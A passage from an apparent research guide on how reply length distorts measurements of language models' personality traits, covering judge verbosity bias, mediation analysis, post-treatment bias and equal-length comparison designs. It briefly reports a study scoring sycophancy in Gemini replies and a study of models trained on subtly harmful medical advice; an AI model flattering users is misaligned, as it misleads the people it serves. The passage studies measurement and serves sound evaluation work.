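Rates can also overcorrect for length. Suppose a chatbot always begins with one kind sentence and then gives information. The kind sentence is 20% of a 5-sentence reply and 7% of a 15-sentence reply, so the chatbot looks less agreeable when the question needs a longer answer. Dividing by length works only if the cues are spread through the text.

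Some word-list measures also include length directly. Han and colleagues studied agents in four settings using LIWC features that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to the Big Five in people. Words per sentence was a feature for both openness and extraversion. In small talk, agents instructed to be extraverted averaged 17.6 words per sentence, compared with 14.2 for introverted ones, and the extraverted agents wrote longer sentences in all four settings. If a researcher uses this feature as a sign of openness, a model that learns to write shorter sentences scores lower on openness by definition.

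### Too little evidence

A classifier or judge usually has to return a score even when the text contains almost no evidence, and the middle of the scale is a sensible default. The judge in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, rates replies from 0 to 100 between two opposite traits, and its instructions reserve 50 for a neutral reply. Such replies are fairly common. When four people labelled 100 replies from models told to show a particular trait, they saw a clear trait in only 79%.

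When a judge gives a neutral score to replies without trait cues, shorter replies score closer to neutral on average because they are less likely to contain a cue. Suppose a judge gives 80 for agreeableness to any reply with an agreeable cue and 50 to the rest. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a cue, 5-sentence replies average 62 and 15-sentence replies average 74. If the cues are disagreeable and earn a 20, the averages are 38 and 26.

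The developer can check whether the scores moved towards the midpoint. If openness and agreeableness fell towards it while neuroticism rose towards it, a lack of evidence could explain all three changes. A real change in the model's character could also produce this pattern, so it would be only a hint that evidence was lacking.

Judges don't always give short responses a neutral score by default. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of interview answers with people's ratings. In 10 of the 40 cases with the largest disagreements, the interviewee had given a short answer such as "mm-hmm", and the judge rated it lower than people did on most measures. Because the analysis covered only the largest disagreements, it doesn't show how large the effect is in general. The ratings also measured answer quality, not personality. But a judge using a trait rubric that runs from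 "no sign of kindness" to "very kind" could likewise give a brief, polite reply the lowest mark.

Harbison and Goel provide the most direct look at personality judgements from texts of different lengths. They asked five language models to label the authors of three sets of texts as high or low on each Big Five trait, then compared the labels with the authors' own questionnaire results. All the authors were people. With five models, two prompts and five traits, there were 50 comparisons for each set:

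| Texts | Average words | Authors | Statistically significant links, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook statuses | 17 | 164 | 4 |
| Students' introductions to their class | 89 | 226 | 7 |
| Stream-of-consciousness essays | 672 | 226 | 34 |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant links in each row, so the statuses contained almost no usable signal. All seven links in the introductions were for extraversion. The essays had a weak signal for every trait. One model's scores for the full set of 2,468 essays had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.22 with the writers' questionnaire scores.

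This comparison can't show that a model needs several hundred words to judge personality, because the texts differed in genre as well as length. The students answered a template that asked about their hobbies and motivation, which probably explains why extraversion was the easiest trait to detect. They were also writing for classmates and teachers, and may have wanted to make a good impression. About 90% of them counted as high in openness and 87% as high in agreeableness, which left little variation for a model to detect. The essay writers were told to write down whatever came to mind. Scoring the first 17 and 89 words of each essay would have tested length better, because the writers and the type of writing would have stayed the same.

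The researchers also tested which words contained the signal. They replaced words about topics and personal details with underscores and kept grammatical words and emotional vocabulary. This cut the essays from 672 words to 471 on average. The correlation for agreeableness hardly changed (0.151 to 0.150), while that for conscientiousness fell from 0.220 to 0.121. The amount of evidence in a text therefore depends on which words it contains as well as how many.

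These results also suggest that short length alone does not explain why models give default answers. A model gave every author the same label in 8 of the 50 comparisons for the introductions, but only once for the much shorter statuses and never for the essays. The polite, upbeat style of the introductions may have mattered more than their length. The models also had to choose between "high" and "low", so they could not give a neutral answer.

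Chatbots may also be given labels that the text doesn't support. The correlations probably don't apply to them, though, because a chatbot's short and long replies may differ much less in style than a Facebook status and an essay do.

The researchers also had only one text per author, while a developer can collect hundreds of replies from a model and average their scores, which reduces random error. Contreras found that model judges' ratings agreed with people's only weakly to moderately on single replies, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, but considerably better on each model's average. Averaging doesn't remove the error if the scores of all short replies are shifted in the same direction, as in the example with the neutral default.

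### Vocabulary variety

A researcher might treat a varied vocabulary as a sign of openness. The simplest measure of variety is the type–token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four distinct words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.

The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text grows. Later words increasingly repeat earlier ones because writers reuse "the", "and" and the main words of the topic. The number of distinct words grows roughly as a power of the text's length, a pattern known as Heaps' law. If the exponent is 0.7 and the first 100 words include 70 distinct ones, then 300 words include about 151. The ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.50 with no change in the writer's vocabulary.

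The retrained model's shorter replies would therefore have a higher type–token ratio, which would make the model look more open. If the developer instead counted distinct words without dividing by the total number of words, the shorter replies would look less varied.

Combining all of a model's replies into one text before calculating the ratio doesn't remove the effect of length, because a hundred short replies still make a shorter text than a hundred long ones. The same problem affects studies that check whether self-training reduces variety. If the replies also get shorter, the ratio can rise and hide the loss.

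### Judges that reward length

A judge may also show verbosity bias, giving a longer reply a higher mark because it is longer, even if the extra text adds nothing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews the early evidence, including studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. It also describes a study in which researchers argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which is a better reason to prefer them than length alone.

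Recent judge models still give longer answers higher marks in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then judged all the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on a 0–5 scale and a rise of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight. The analysis compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each answer.

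That is a large effect, but some of it may reflect better answers. Completeness was one of the five criteria, and longer medical answers often cover more. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so there was no independent check on whether the longer ones were better.

By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge.

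Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the bias more directly, with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these ties. The score runs from −1 if the judge always prefers the shorter answer to 1 if it always prefers the longer one. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested:

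| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation between length and choice on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The studies used the same models, so the disagreement must come from the answers or from the way each study measured the bias. The MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length, and these differences can hide a preference for longer text. Still, correlations this close to zero are surprising, because the judges agreed with people on about 80–85% of the pairs where people had a preference, and people often prefer wordier replies.

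The padded pairs are better evidence about length itself because their content stays nearly the same, but 50 pairs are too few to establish a preference as small as Claude Sonnet 4's. Norman and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the one pairwise rubric they used. Scoring a trait in one reply at a time is a different task, and the closest match to it is the 0–5 scoring in Ansari and colleagues, where length mattered a lot.

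Reward models, which score replies during training, can give higher scores to shorter text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on concise and verbose versions of solutions to school maths problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Because scorers differ in this way, lowering all scores for length would make some of them worse.

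The effect of formatting can also be mistaken for an effect of length, because longer chatbot replies often have more headings and bullet points. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content (+0.40 to +0.76), but two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average.

Telling the judge to ignore length changes very little. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added this instruction for four judges that compared answers about scientific literature, and 97–99% of their choices stayed the same. Either length was already hardly affecting these judges, or they couldn't follow the instruction. The result doesn't show which, so the instruction is weak protection against length bias.

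All of these studies concern judgements of quality. The closest evidence about a trait comes from *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which used judges to rate sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. Across 1,200 replies, the correlation between length and the sycophancy score was 0.18, but it varied with the type of request: 0.55 when users claimed authority to pressure the model, 0.51 when they proposed something unethical, and −0.16 when they wanted praise for themselves.

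The negative correlation is strong evidence that length alone didn't determine these scores. When users wanted praise, the most sycophantic replies were short and gushing. The large positive correlations may also reflect the content of the replies rather than a bias towards length, since a model can refuse an unethical request in two sentences but needs more space to go along with it. But the judges may have favoured length slightly throughout, with content outweighing that preference in one category. The study didn't control length, and its author says it can't separate these explanations.

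Sycophancy is also an undesirable trait, so these results are weak evidence of how a judge treats openness or agreeableness. If a judge favors longer replies, it might score them higher on every desirable trait. Openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness would rise with length, and neuroticism would fall. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It is a plausible risk when one judge rates all five traits together, but we can't tell from the studies of quality how large it is.

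### Openings, endings and cut-off replies

A chatbot often thanks or reassures the user in its first sentence and offers more help in its last, with the information in between. Agreeableness may therefore be easiest to see at the two ends, while openness may depend more on the examples and ideas in the middle. A complete reply and the start of a longer one can give a scorer different evidence even if they have the same number of words.

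In an early example, *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) gave language models statements from a Big Five questionnaire, such as "I am full of ideas", and let the models continue the text. They used a classifier to estimate whether each continuation was closer to, say, openness or its opposite, then converted the result to a score from 1 to 5.

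They scored each continuation from GPT-2, a small 2019 model, in three ways: as a whole, by its first sentence alone, and by the median score of its sentences. They compared the resulting distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match another.

| Trait | First sentence compared with whole text | Median sentence compared with whole text |
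|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Emotional stability | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Openness | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Agreeableness scores depended least on how much of the text the classifier processed, and openness scores depended most. The right-hand column is more informative about length because the median uses every sentence. Openness scores still changed as much there as they did with the first sentence alone, so the classifier's openness score for a whole text was quite different from its typical score for the sentences in it. For emotional stability, the median was much closer to the whole-text score than the first sentence's score was, so part of the first-sentence difference probably came from relying on a single, possibly unrepresentative sentence.

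The distances don't show whether longer texts scored higher or lower. GPT-2's text was also rambling and unlike a modern chatbot's replies, so the order of the traits may not hold today. The other models checked this way, including GPT-3, produced single sentences, so the three methods gave the same results for them.

Karra and colleagues also found that when they gave the classifier whole documents, most scores came out close to the neutral 3. They thought this was because long documents mix conflicting signs of a trait with many sentences that show no trait, so they split the documents into sentences and short paragraphs. A classifier's scores can therefore drift towards neutral when it has too little text or too much, so the relationship between length and score need not be linear.

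A token limit adds another problem because it cuts off the end of a reply. The closing offer of help is lost, and a judge rating conscientiousness may treat an unfinished sentence as careless. Missing endings do affect judges' ratings, at least for quality. In 25 pairs where Soumik had cut one answer short, all five judges chose the complete version 88–100% of the time. Two of these judges didn't favour padding, which suggests that they were responding to the missing content rather than to length itself.

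Cutting text short can also reverse a comparison between models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models play the doctor in conversations with a simulated patient, then showed the judges either the first two turns or longer stretches of the same conversations. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first when the judges saw two turns, only one of them from the doctor, and last when they saw all eight turns.

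## Deciding whether length is a nuisance or part of the effect

Before comparing only replies of equal length, the developer has to decide whether to remove the effects of length at all. The retrained model's replies might be shorter because of a mistake in the test or because the training shortened them. For a trait like extraversion, writing less might even be the personality change the developer is looking for. Any of these could produce the same scores and word counts, so the developer has to work out why the lengths differ.

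Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations, draw such possibilities as diagrams in which an arrow means "affects". *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows how to use these diagrams to decide which variables to control for.

### Length differences that come from the test

Suppose the developer tested the old model with a limit of 1,000 tokens and, some months later, tested the new one with a limit of 300. The diagram is:

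- token limit → length → score

Training isn't part of this chain, so length is a confounder that makes training seem to have an effect it didn't have. This case is easy to decide because nobody wants to keep such a difference. The best way to remove it is to rerun the test with the same length limit, since no statistical correction can restore the sentences that the lower limit cut off.

Unequal prompts are a bigger problem. If the old model answered mostly requests for personal advice and the new one answered mostly factual questions, there are two paths:

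- prompts → length → score
- prompts → score

If two models are tested on different prompts, the prompts can affect kindness scores both through reply length and directly, since factual questions offer few chances to be kind at any length. Comparing replies of equal length would remove only the effect through length, while giving both models the same prompts removes both effects. When the test itself causes a difference in length, it's better to fix the test than to correct for length afterwards.

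### Length differences that come from the training

Now suppose that the prompts and settings were identical and the new model's replies are still shorter. Then the training shortened them, and length is a mediator:

- training → length → score
- training → score

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a path through a mediator is one of the ways a cause has its effect. The total effect of the training is the whole difference it makes to the score, and the direct effect is the part of that difference that does not pass through length.

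If the training cut out the sentences in which the old model thanked and reassured people, users get less kindness than before, and the total effect includes this loss. An equal-length comparison tests only whether the new model would still score lower if its replies were as long as the old model's. That can be worth knowing, but it is a mistake to present the result as the whole effect of training. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment bias, which *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines as controlling for an intermediate variable on the path from cause to outcome.

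Personas can also change response length. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave coding models the personas of engineers with different working styles. On GPT-5.5, a persona called Ron, whose description included a cue to be brief, cut the output by 25% in characters, while one called Maya left it about the same. Comparing the two personas at equal length would discard the brevity specified in Ron's description. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) treats length as a mediator for this reason.

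In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), models with an expert role wrote longer replies than models without one, and the additions were often caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. Removing length from such a comparison therefore also removes some of the caveats and recommendations.

The arrow from length to score can stand for two different things, though. A longer reply may contain more kind remarks, which a user would notice as well as the judge. Or the judge may give higher marks to padding, as three of the five judges in Soumik's test did. If so, the training shortened the replies and the judge scored them as less agreeable, though users would see no drop in agreeableness. Length mediates the score either way, but the developer would want the measured effect to include the loss of kind remarks and exclude the judge's bias. An equal-length comparison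 removes both. Having the judge score padded copies of the same replies would give some idea of how much of the effect is bias.

### Length as part of the trait

For some traits, writing a lot is one of the ways in which the trait shows itself:

- training → extraversion → length → score
- training → extraversion → other signs of extraversion → score

A scorer is right to take length into account when length is part of how a trait shows. If a new model is less extraverted than the old one and shows this mainly by writing less, a comparison of equal-length responses could miss the change.

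Some instruments include items about response length. *LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2024) rewrites the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about how a language model writes. One extraversion item is "To what extent do you produce lengthy responses?" Another, which is reverse-scored, asks to what extent the model answers only the question itself, without any extension. Both are among the seven extraversion items in the final version. If a model's score on each of these two items moved one point towards brevity and nothing else changed, its extraversion score would fall by about 0.29 points.

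The model answers each LMLPA question in one sentence, which another model converts to a number. The score is therefore still a self-report, and a retrained model could write half as much and get the same score. A developer using this test could report extraversion with and without the two items about talkativeness. This is simpler than a statistical correction and shows how much of a change in extraversion comes from those items.

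Length can also affect the measurement of a trait it isn't obviously part of. In one of the nine conscientiousness items, the model reports to what extent it does "not strive to answer questions with elaborated responses". A psychologist consulted by Zheng and colleagues suggested this wording because "elaborate" implies careful preparation and organisation, but a model could easily take the word to mean "long".

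The definitions of agreeableness and openness don't mention length, so it helps to check whether people with these traits write more. *Social Interactions Mediated by the Internet and the Big-Five* (Mercado, Hume and colleagues, 2023) studied 142 students at universities in Italy, Mongolia, Britain and Paraguay, who used a chatbot to ask and answer one another's questions. The logarithm of answer length had a correlation of 0.12 with the writer's agreeableness, 0.10 with openness and 0.09 with extraversion.

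These correlations are weak and vary a lot between universities. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.18 in London and almost exactly zero in Mongolia, and for extraversion it ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. The analysis covered 5,688 answers from only 142 people, so the statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. Still, agreeable and open students wrote more mainly when the question was longer, which makes sense because almost anyone gives a short answer to a question like "How are you?"

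The length of people's answers may slightly reflect their agreeableness and openness, and correcting for length would remove that signal along with the effects of everything else that makes answers long. With correlations this low, the loss is probably small. But a trait might affect length more or less in language models than it does in people.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, provide some evidence on models. They had three agents debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds, with two copies of a weaker model speaking before a stronger one. They told one side to be high or low in either agreeableness or extraversion. For extraversion, they asked for a confident and assertive manner or a reserved and cautious one, without mentioning length. They instructed all the agents to explain their answers very briefly.

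Agents with high-extraversion prompts generally wrote longer justifications than those with low-extraversion prompts, even though they were asked to be brief. The agreeableness prompts had no consistent effect on length, but they did affect how often each side's answer won. Xu and colleagues looked at questions where the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won. The stronger model's answer won 9.6 percentage points more often when that model had a low-agreeableness prompt than when it had no personality prompt, and 11.1 points less often when it had a high-agreeableness prompt.

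An agent's agreeableness can therefore change how it behaves without changing how much it writes. This is good evidence that length isn't an essential part of agreeableness in these models. However, the low-agreeableness prompt told agents to resist changing their answers, so some of the change in the debates came from agents following instructions. One-line justifications of exam answers also leave less room for warmth than ordinary conversation, where an agreeable chatbot might well write more when a user is upset.

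The developer should treat length as part of extraversion, and as a mediator for agreeableness. Openness is harder to place because Xu and colleagues didn't test it, and the evidence linking it to longer text is the weak correlation among the students and the longer sentences that Han and colleagues found in agents instructed to be high in openness. It seems reasonable to treat length as a mediator for openness too, but with less confidence.

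### Splitting the total effect

When length is a mediator, a simple formula splits the difference between two models into its parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on length × effect of length on score)

*A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* sets out three regressions. The first predicts the score from the condition alone, which gives the total effect. The second predicts length from the condition. The third predicts the score from the condition and length together, which gives the direct effect and the effect of each extra word. In this simple model, the researcher can find the part of the effect that passes through length by multiplying the condition's effect on length by the effect of each extra word, or get the same result by subtracting the direct effect from the total.

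Suppose that training cuts the average reply from 300 words to 200, and that agreeableness falls from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Suppose also that, among replies from the same model, each extra 100 words adds 0.3 points. The loss of 100 words then accounts for −0.3, and the direct effect is −0.2:

−0.5 = −0.2 + (−100 words × 0.003 points per word)

The two parts can also have opposite signs. If writing 100 fewer words lowered the new model's score by 0.3 points and its warmer tone raised it by 0.3, the total effect would be zero. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that nothing had changed.

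The formula depends on some strong assumptions. The relationship between length and score has to be a straight line, so that going from 50 words to 150 adds as much as going from 450 to 550. This is doubtful for any score that levels off once a reply contains a clear sign of the trait. Each extra word must also add the same amount in both models. Suppose that the old model uses its extra words to be kind, while the new one uses them for technical detail:

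| Reply length | Old model's score | New model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| 300 words | 3.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 |

The new model is as agreeable as the old one in short replies and much less agreeable in long ones, so there is no single direct effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the "controlled direct effect", the effect with the mediator (here, length) held at a chosen value, then depends on the value chosen. Subtracting it from the total effect therefore doesn't give a meaningful measure of how much of the effect is due to length. The developer can still report the difference between the models at 200 words and at 300 words, which is more informative than an average of the two.

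The formula also assumes that nothing else affects both length and score. This assumption is the hardest to defend, and it can be false even when the developer has run a fair test.

### When a hidden factor affects both length and score

Consider how far a reply engages with its topic, in the sense of taking up the ideas in the prompt and developing them. Such replies are likely to be longer and to score higher for openness. Suppose that engagement adds 100 words and one point of openness, and that half of each model's replies are engaged. Suppose also that training cuts every reply by 100 words and does nothing to openness, and that length itself has no effect on the score:

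| | Replies that don't engage | Replies that engage |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 words, openness 3 | 300 words, openness 4 |
| New model | 100 words, openness 3 | 200 words, openness 4 |

Both models average 3.5, so the estimated total effect is zero, which is correct. But if the developer compares replies of equal length, only the 200-word replies can be used. The old model's replies score 3 at that length and the new model's score 4, so the new model looks one point more open. Regression gives the same wrong result. Within each model, 100 extra words go with one extra point, so the formula gives a direct effect of +1 and an effect through length of −1, when both are actually zero.

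The equal-length comparison matches the old model's unengaged replies with the new model's engaged ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls a variable with two causes a collider, and gives hospital patients as an example. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital, then among patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other. Similarly, when a model that usually writes little produces a 200-word reply, something else probably made it long.

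Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, show that this can happen in a real experiment. They call the problem post-treatment bias because it comes from controlling for something the treatment has already changed. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court. The participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to keep her in her post.

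The endorsement lowered support by 0.21 points. The researchers had assigned it at random, so this is a trustworthy estimate of its total effect. They then controlled for how far each person's politics seemed to be from the judge's, as a reviewer might ask. But people had placed the judge on a political scale after reading the biography, so the endorsement could have affected where they placed the judge.

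| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| Everyone, no adjustment | −0.21 |
| Everyone, adjusted for political distance | −0.06 |
| Only people who saw the judge as close to them | +0.26 |
| Only people who saw the judge as further away | −0.46 |

The adjusted estimate wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that political distance explained the whole effect, because the analysis compared different kinds of people. Among people who felt close to the judge, the endorsement seemed to help her, but those who had read about it were more conservative than those who hadn't (4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), because it had made her look more conservative.

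Keeping only replies of 150 to 250 words is the same kind of selection, and so is dropping very short replies because they contain too little to score. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others, and the original researchers also compared how friendly the answers were. But if the less friendly officials were the ones who ignored Latino names, the answers those names did receive would make officials seem friendlier to them than they were. If a retrained model writes more curt replies and the developer throws out every reply under 50 words, the new model's scores will be inflated in the same way.

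The bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers not to control for anything the treatment could have changed. Of the 75 experiments they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 35 controlled for such a variable. Checking that the variable's average is similar in the two groups is not enough, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

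That advice is a bit too strict for the developer, who may have good reason to ask about replies of equal length, particularly if the judge rewards padding. In *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) accept that the usual check, adding the mediator to see whether the effect disappears, can be biased. But they argue that researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect without bias under certain conditions, including having measured the other factors that matter.

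A developer is in a better position to meet these conditions than a political scientist, because both models can answer the same prompt a hundred times, while a person can read only one version of the biography. Comparing replies to the same prompt holds the topic constant, which removes much of the hidden variation. Some remains, because the same model may develop an idea at length in one reply to a prompt and answer briefly in another.

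The developer can't measure everything that differs between two such replies, so it helps to estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for mediation analyses in general, because their assumptions often fail in practice. The finding is fairly safe if engagement would have to add two points of openness to explain the difference, but not if a tenth of a point would be enough.

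### State the question first and report both differences

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* blames most of the confusion about mediation on researchers who run a statistical model before defining what they want to know. For trait scores, the questions are easy to write down, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do users now get less agreeable replies? | All replies as written |
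| Is the new model less agreeable in replies of a given length? | Replies of equal length, to the same prompts |
| Did different test settings cause the drop? | A new test with identical settings |
| Is the new model less extraverted? | All replies as written, with length reported as one of the signs |

The developer should choose the main question before looking at the scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to correct for length only when a drop in scores is unwelcome, rather than when it supports a theory.

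Whatever the main question is, the developer should report the total difference and the equal-length difference side by side, along with the average length in each condition. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) does this for patient descriptions written by a language model. It compared descriptions based on a psychological account of the patient's problem with ones written without it, first using all the descriptions and then only pairs of similar length. With length matched, the difference in how strongly a description conveyed a sense of current threat fell from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.03, while the differences in the patient's coping strategies and appraisals stayed large. Reporting both results shows readers that length matters for one measure and hardly at all for the others.

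In the earlier example, the developer would report that agreeableness fell by 0.5 points overall and by 0.2 points at equal length, while replies became 100 words shorter. These two differences are useful even without the causal claim that length "explains" 60% of the drop, which needs all the assumptions behind the formula, including the absence of hidden factors.

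## Comparing replies of equal length

To compare the models at equal length, the developer can ask both for replies of a set length, or let them write freely and adjust for length in the analysis. Asking for a set length changes what the models write. Letting them write freely keeps the replies that users would see, but few of the two models' replies may match in length.

### Identical prompts, settings and limits

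With either approach, both models should answer the same prompts with the same settings, so that the test itself doesn't cause a difference in length.

The token limit should be high enough for almost every reply to finish. Hyojung Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, retrained a Qwen model to answer in a shorter, plainer style. A limit of 700 tokens cut off 74.6% of the original model's replies, which hid part of the difference in length between the two models. When Han raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for a sample of 150 prompts, every reply finished, and the median length rose from 1,329 characters to about 1,480. The developer can catch this by counting the replies that stop at the limit.

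Equal token limits don't always leave equal room for the visible reply. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, excluded the reasoning model Kimi-K2.6 from its main comparison for this reason. When the researchers asked for compressed answers under tighter limits, the model's hidden reasoning used up the tokens, and 99–100% of its answers were empty.

The reasoning setting can also change the behaviour under test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful advice. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. If the developer tested the old model with reasoning on and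 the new one with it off, the comparison would mix the effects of the setting and the retraining.

The better way to get steadier scores is to collect several replies to each prompt and average their scores. The extra replies also give the developer a wider range of lengths to compare. Some researchers instead lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

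The unit of length matters when a test covers several languages. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) counted words, characters and tokens because Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart. The same content can therefore have fewer words but more tokens in Norwegian than in English. A developer who tests in both languages should compare lengths only within each language.

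### Asking for a length

The developer can add an instruction such as "Answer in about 150 words" to every prompt and compare the scores at each requested length. This shows whether the models differ when a user asks both for the same amount of text.

Han used this method to find out why the retrained model left out risk warnings when it discussed investments, such as the warning that investors can lose their money. The retrained model included about 22 percentage points fewer of the required warnings than the original. Han asked both models for replies of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap shrank to 3–5 points at the two longer lengths and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. Han didn't use the token limit to shorten the replies, because that could have cut off a warning at the end. Han's records don't establish which model produced each set of replies, so the design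 is more useful here than the exact figures.

Han grouped the replies by requested length rather than actual length. Both models received the same requests, so this comparison doesn't select unusual replies from either. Grouping by actual length would again let hidden factors, such as how far a reply engages with its topic, affect the comparison.

The drawback is that models given the same length instruction may still write replies of different lengths. When Han asked for 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062, while a version trained to give the warnings wrote 620. *RECOM* (2026) asked five models for answers of under 50 words and got averages from 11.9 to 32.8 words, a 2.8-fold difference within the limit. The developer should therefore request a target length rather than a maximum.

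Giving models the same exact length target doesn't guarantee replies of equal length. In *LIFEBench* (2025), 23 of 26 models scored below 60 for following exact length requests, and the best scored 75.4. Current models probably do better, especially on short replies, but the developer should still report the median length and the spread for each model at each target.

A length request can also change the style of a reply. When told to be brief, one model may cut thanks and reassurance before any information, while another cuts examples first. A comparison of the two at 100 words would then partly measure how each model shortens its replies. Testing several lengths helps, especially if they include each model's usual length. If a model's trait score changes a lot between replies with no length request and replies where it is asked for its usual length, the request is probably affecting the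 score.

### Cutting replies to the same length

A simpler method is to score only the first k words of every reply. This compares how the two models begin their replies, which is narrower than comparing how agreeable or open they are.

Choosing k is difficult. If k is 100, the developer must either keep replies that are already shorter, which leaves the lengths unequal, or drop them, which removes the new model's most typical replies. A smaller k avoids this problem but leaves less text to score.

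Cutting also affects the two models differently. The model with short replies keeps most of its endings, while the model with longer replies loses its closing offers of help and anything else it tends to put late in a reply.

Han measured what such a cut removes while preparing training data for another experiment. The texts were 519 model-written replies, which Han cut at the end of a sentence to match the length of rewritten versions:

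| Feature | Full replies | Cut replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| Request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| Hedge | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| List | 58.0% | 15.2% |

A reply usually starts with an answer, followed by questions and qualifications. A judge might therefore see the cut replies as more assertive and less considerate than the full ones, even though the same model wrote both.

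*CAVEWOMAN* shows how much cutting answers short can change a result. The researchers asked models for compressed answers and used a separate program to check whether these meant the same as the full answers. For six models that didn't reason first, the program found a mismatch in 51.9% of cases. To test whether length alone explained some of the mismatches, the researchers cut the full answers to the length of the compressed ones and checked again. The mismatch rate rose to 80.4% overall and from 18.3% to 92.0% for GPT-4o on school maths problems, probably because a cut solution often stops before the final answer.

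Cutting replies to equal length is a poor way to compare whole replies. It's useful if a developer only wants to compare openings, for example to check whether a new model has stopped greeting people warmly.

### Comparing replies within length bands

To illustrate the remaining methods, suppose the developer has 200 prompts and one reply to each from the old model and the new one. A judge rates each reply's openness and agreeableness from 1 to 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every short reply has 50 words, every medium one 100 and every long one 200.

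| Length | Replies, old | Replies, new | Openness, old | Openness, new | Agreeableness, old | Agreeableness, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 120 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Long | 120 | 20 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| All | 200 | 200 | 4.90 | 4.30 | 5.35 | 4.85 |

The bottom row weights each band by its number of replies. For openness:

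- old model: (20 × 4.0 + 60 × 4.6 + 120 × 5.2) / 200 = 4.90
- new model: (120 × 4.0 + 60 × 4.6 + 20 × 5.2) / 200 = 4.30

And for agreeableness:

- old model: (20 × 5.2 + 60 × 5.3 + 120 × 5.4) / 200 = 5.35
- new model: (120 × 4.8 + 60 × 4.9 + 20 × 5.0) / 200 = 4.85

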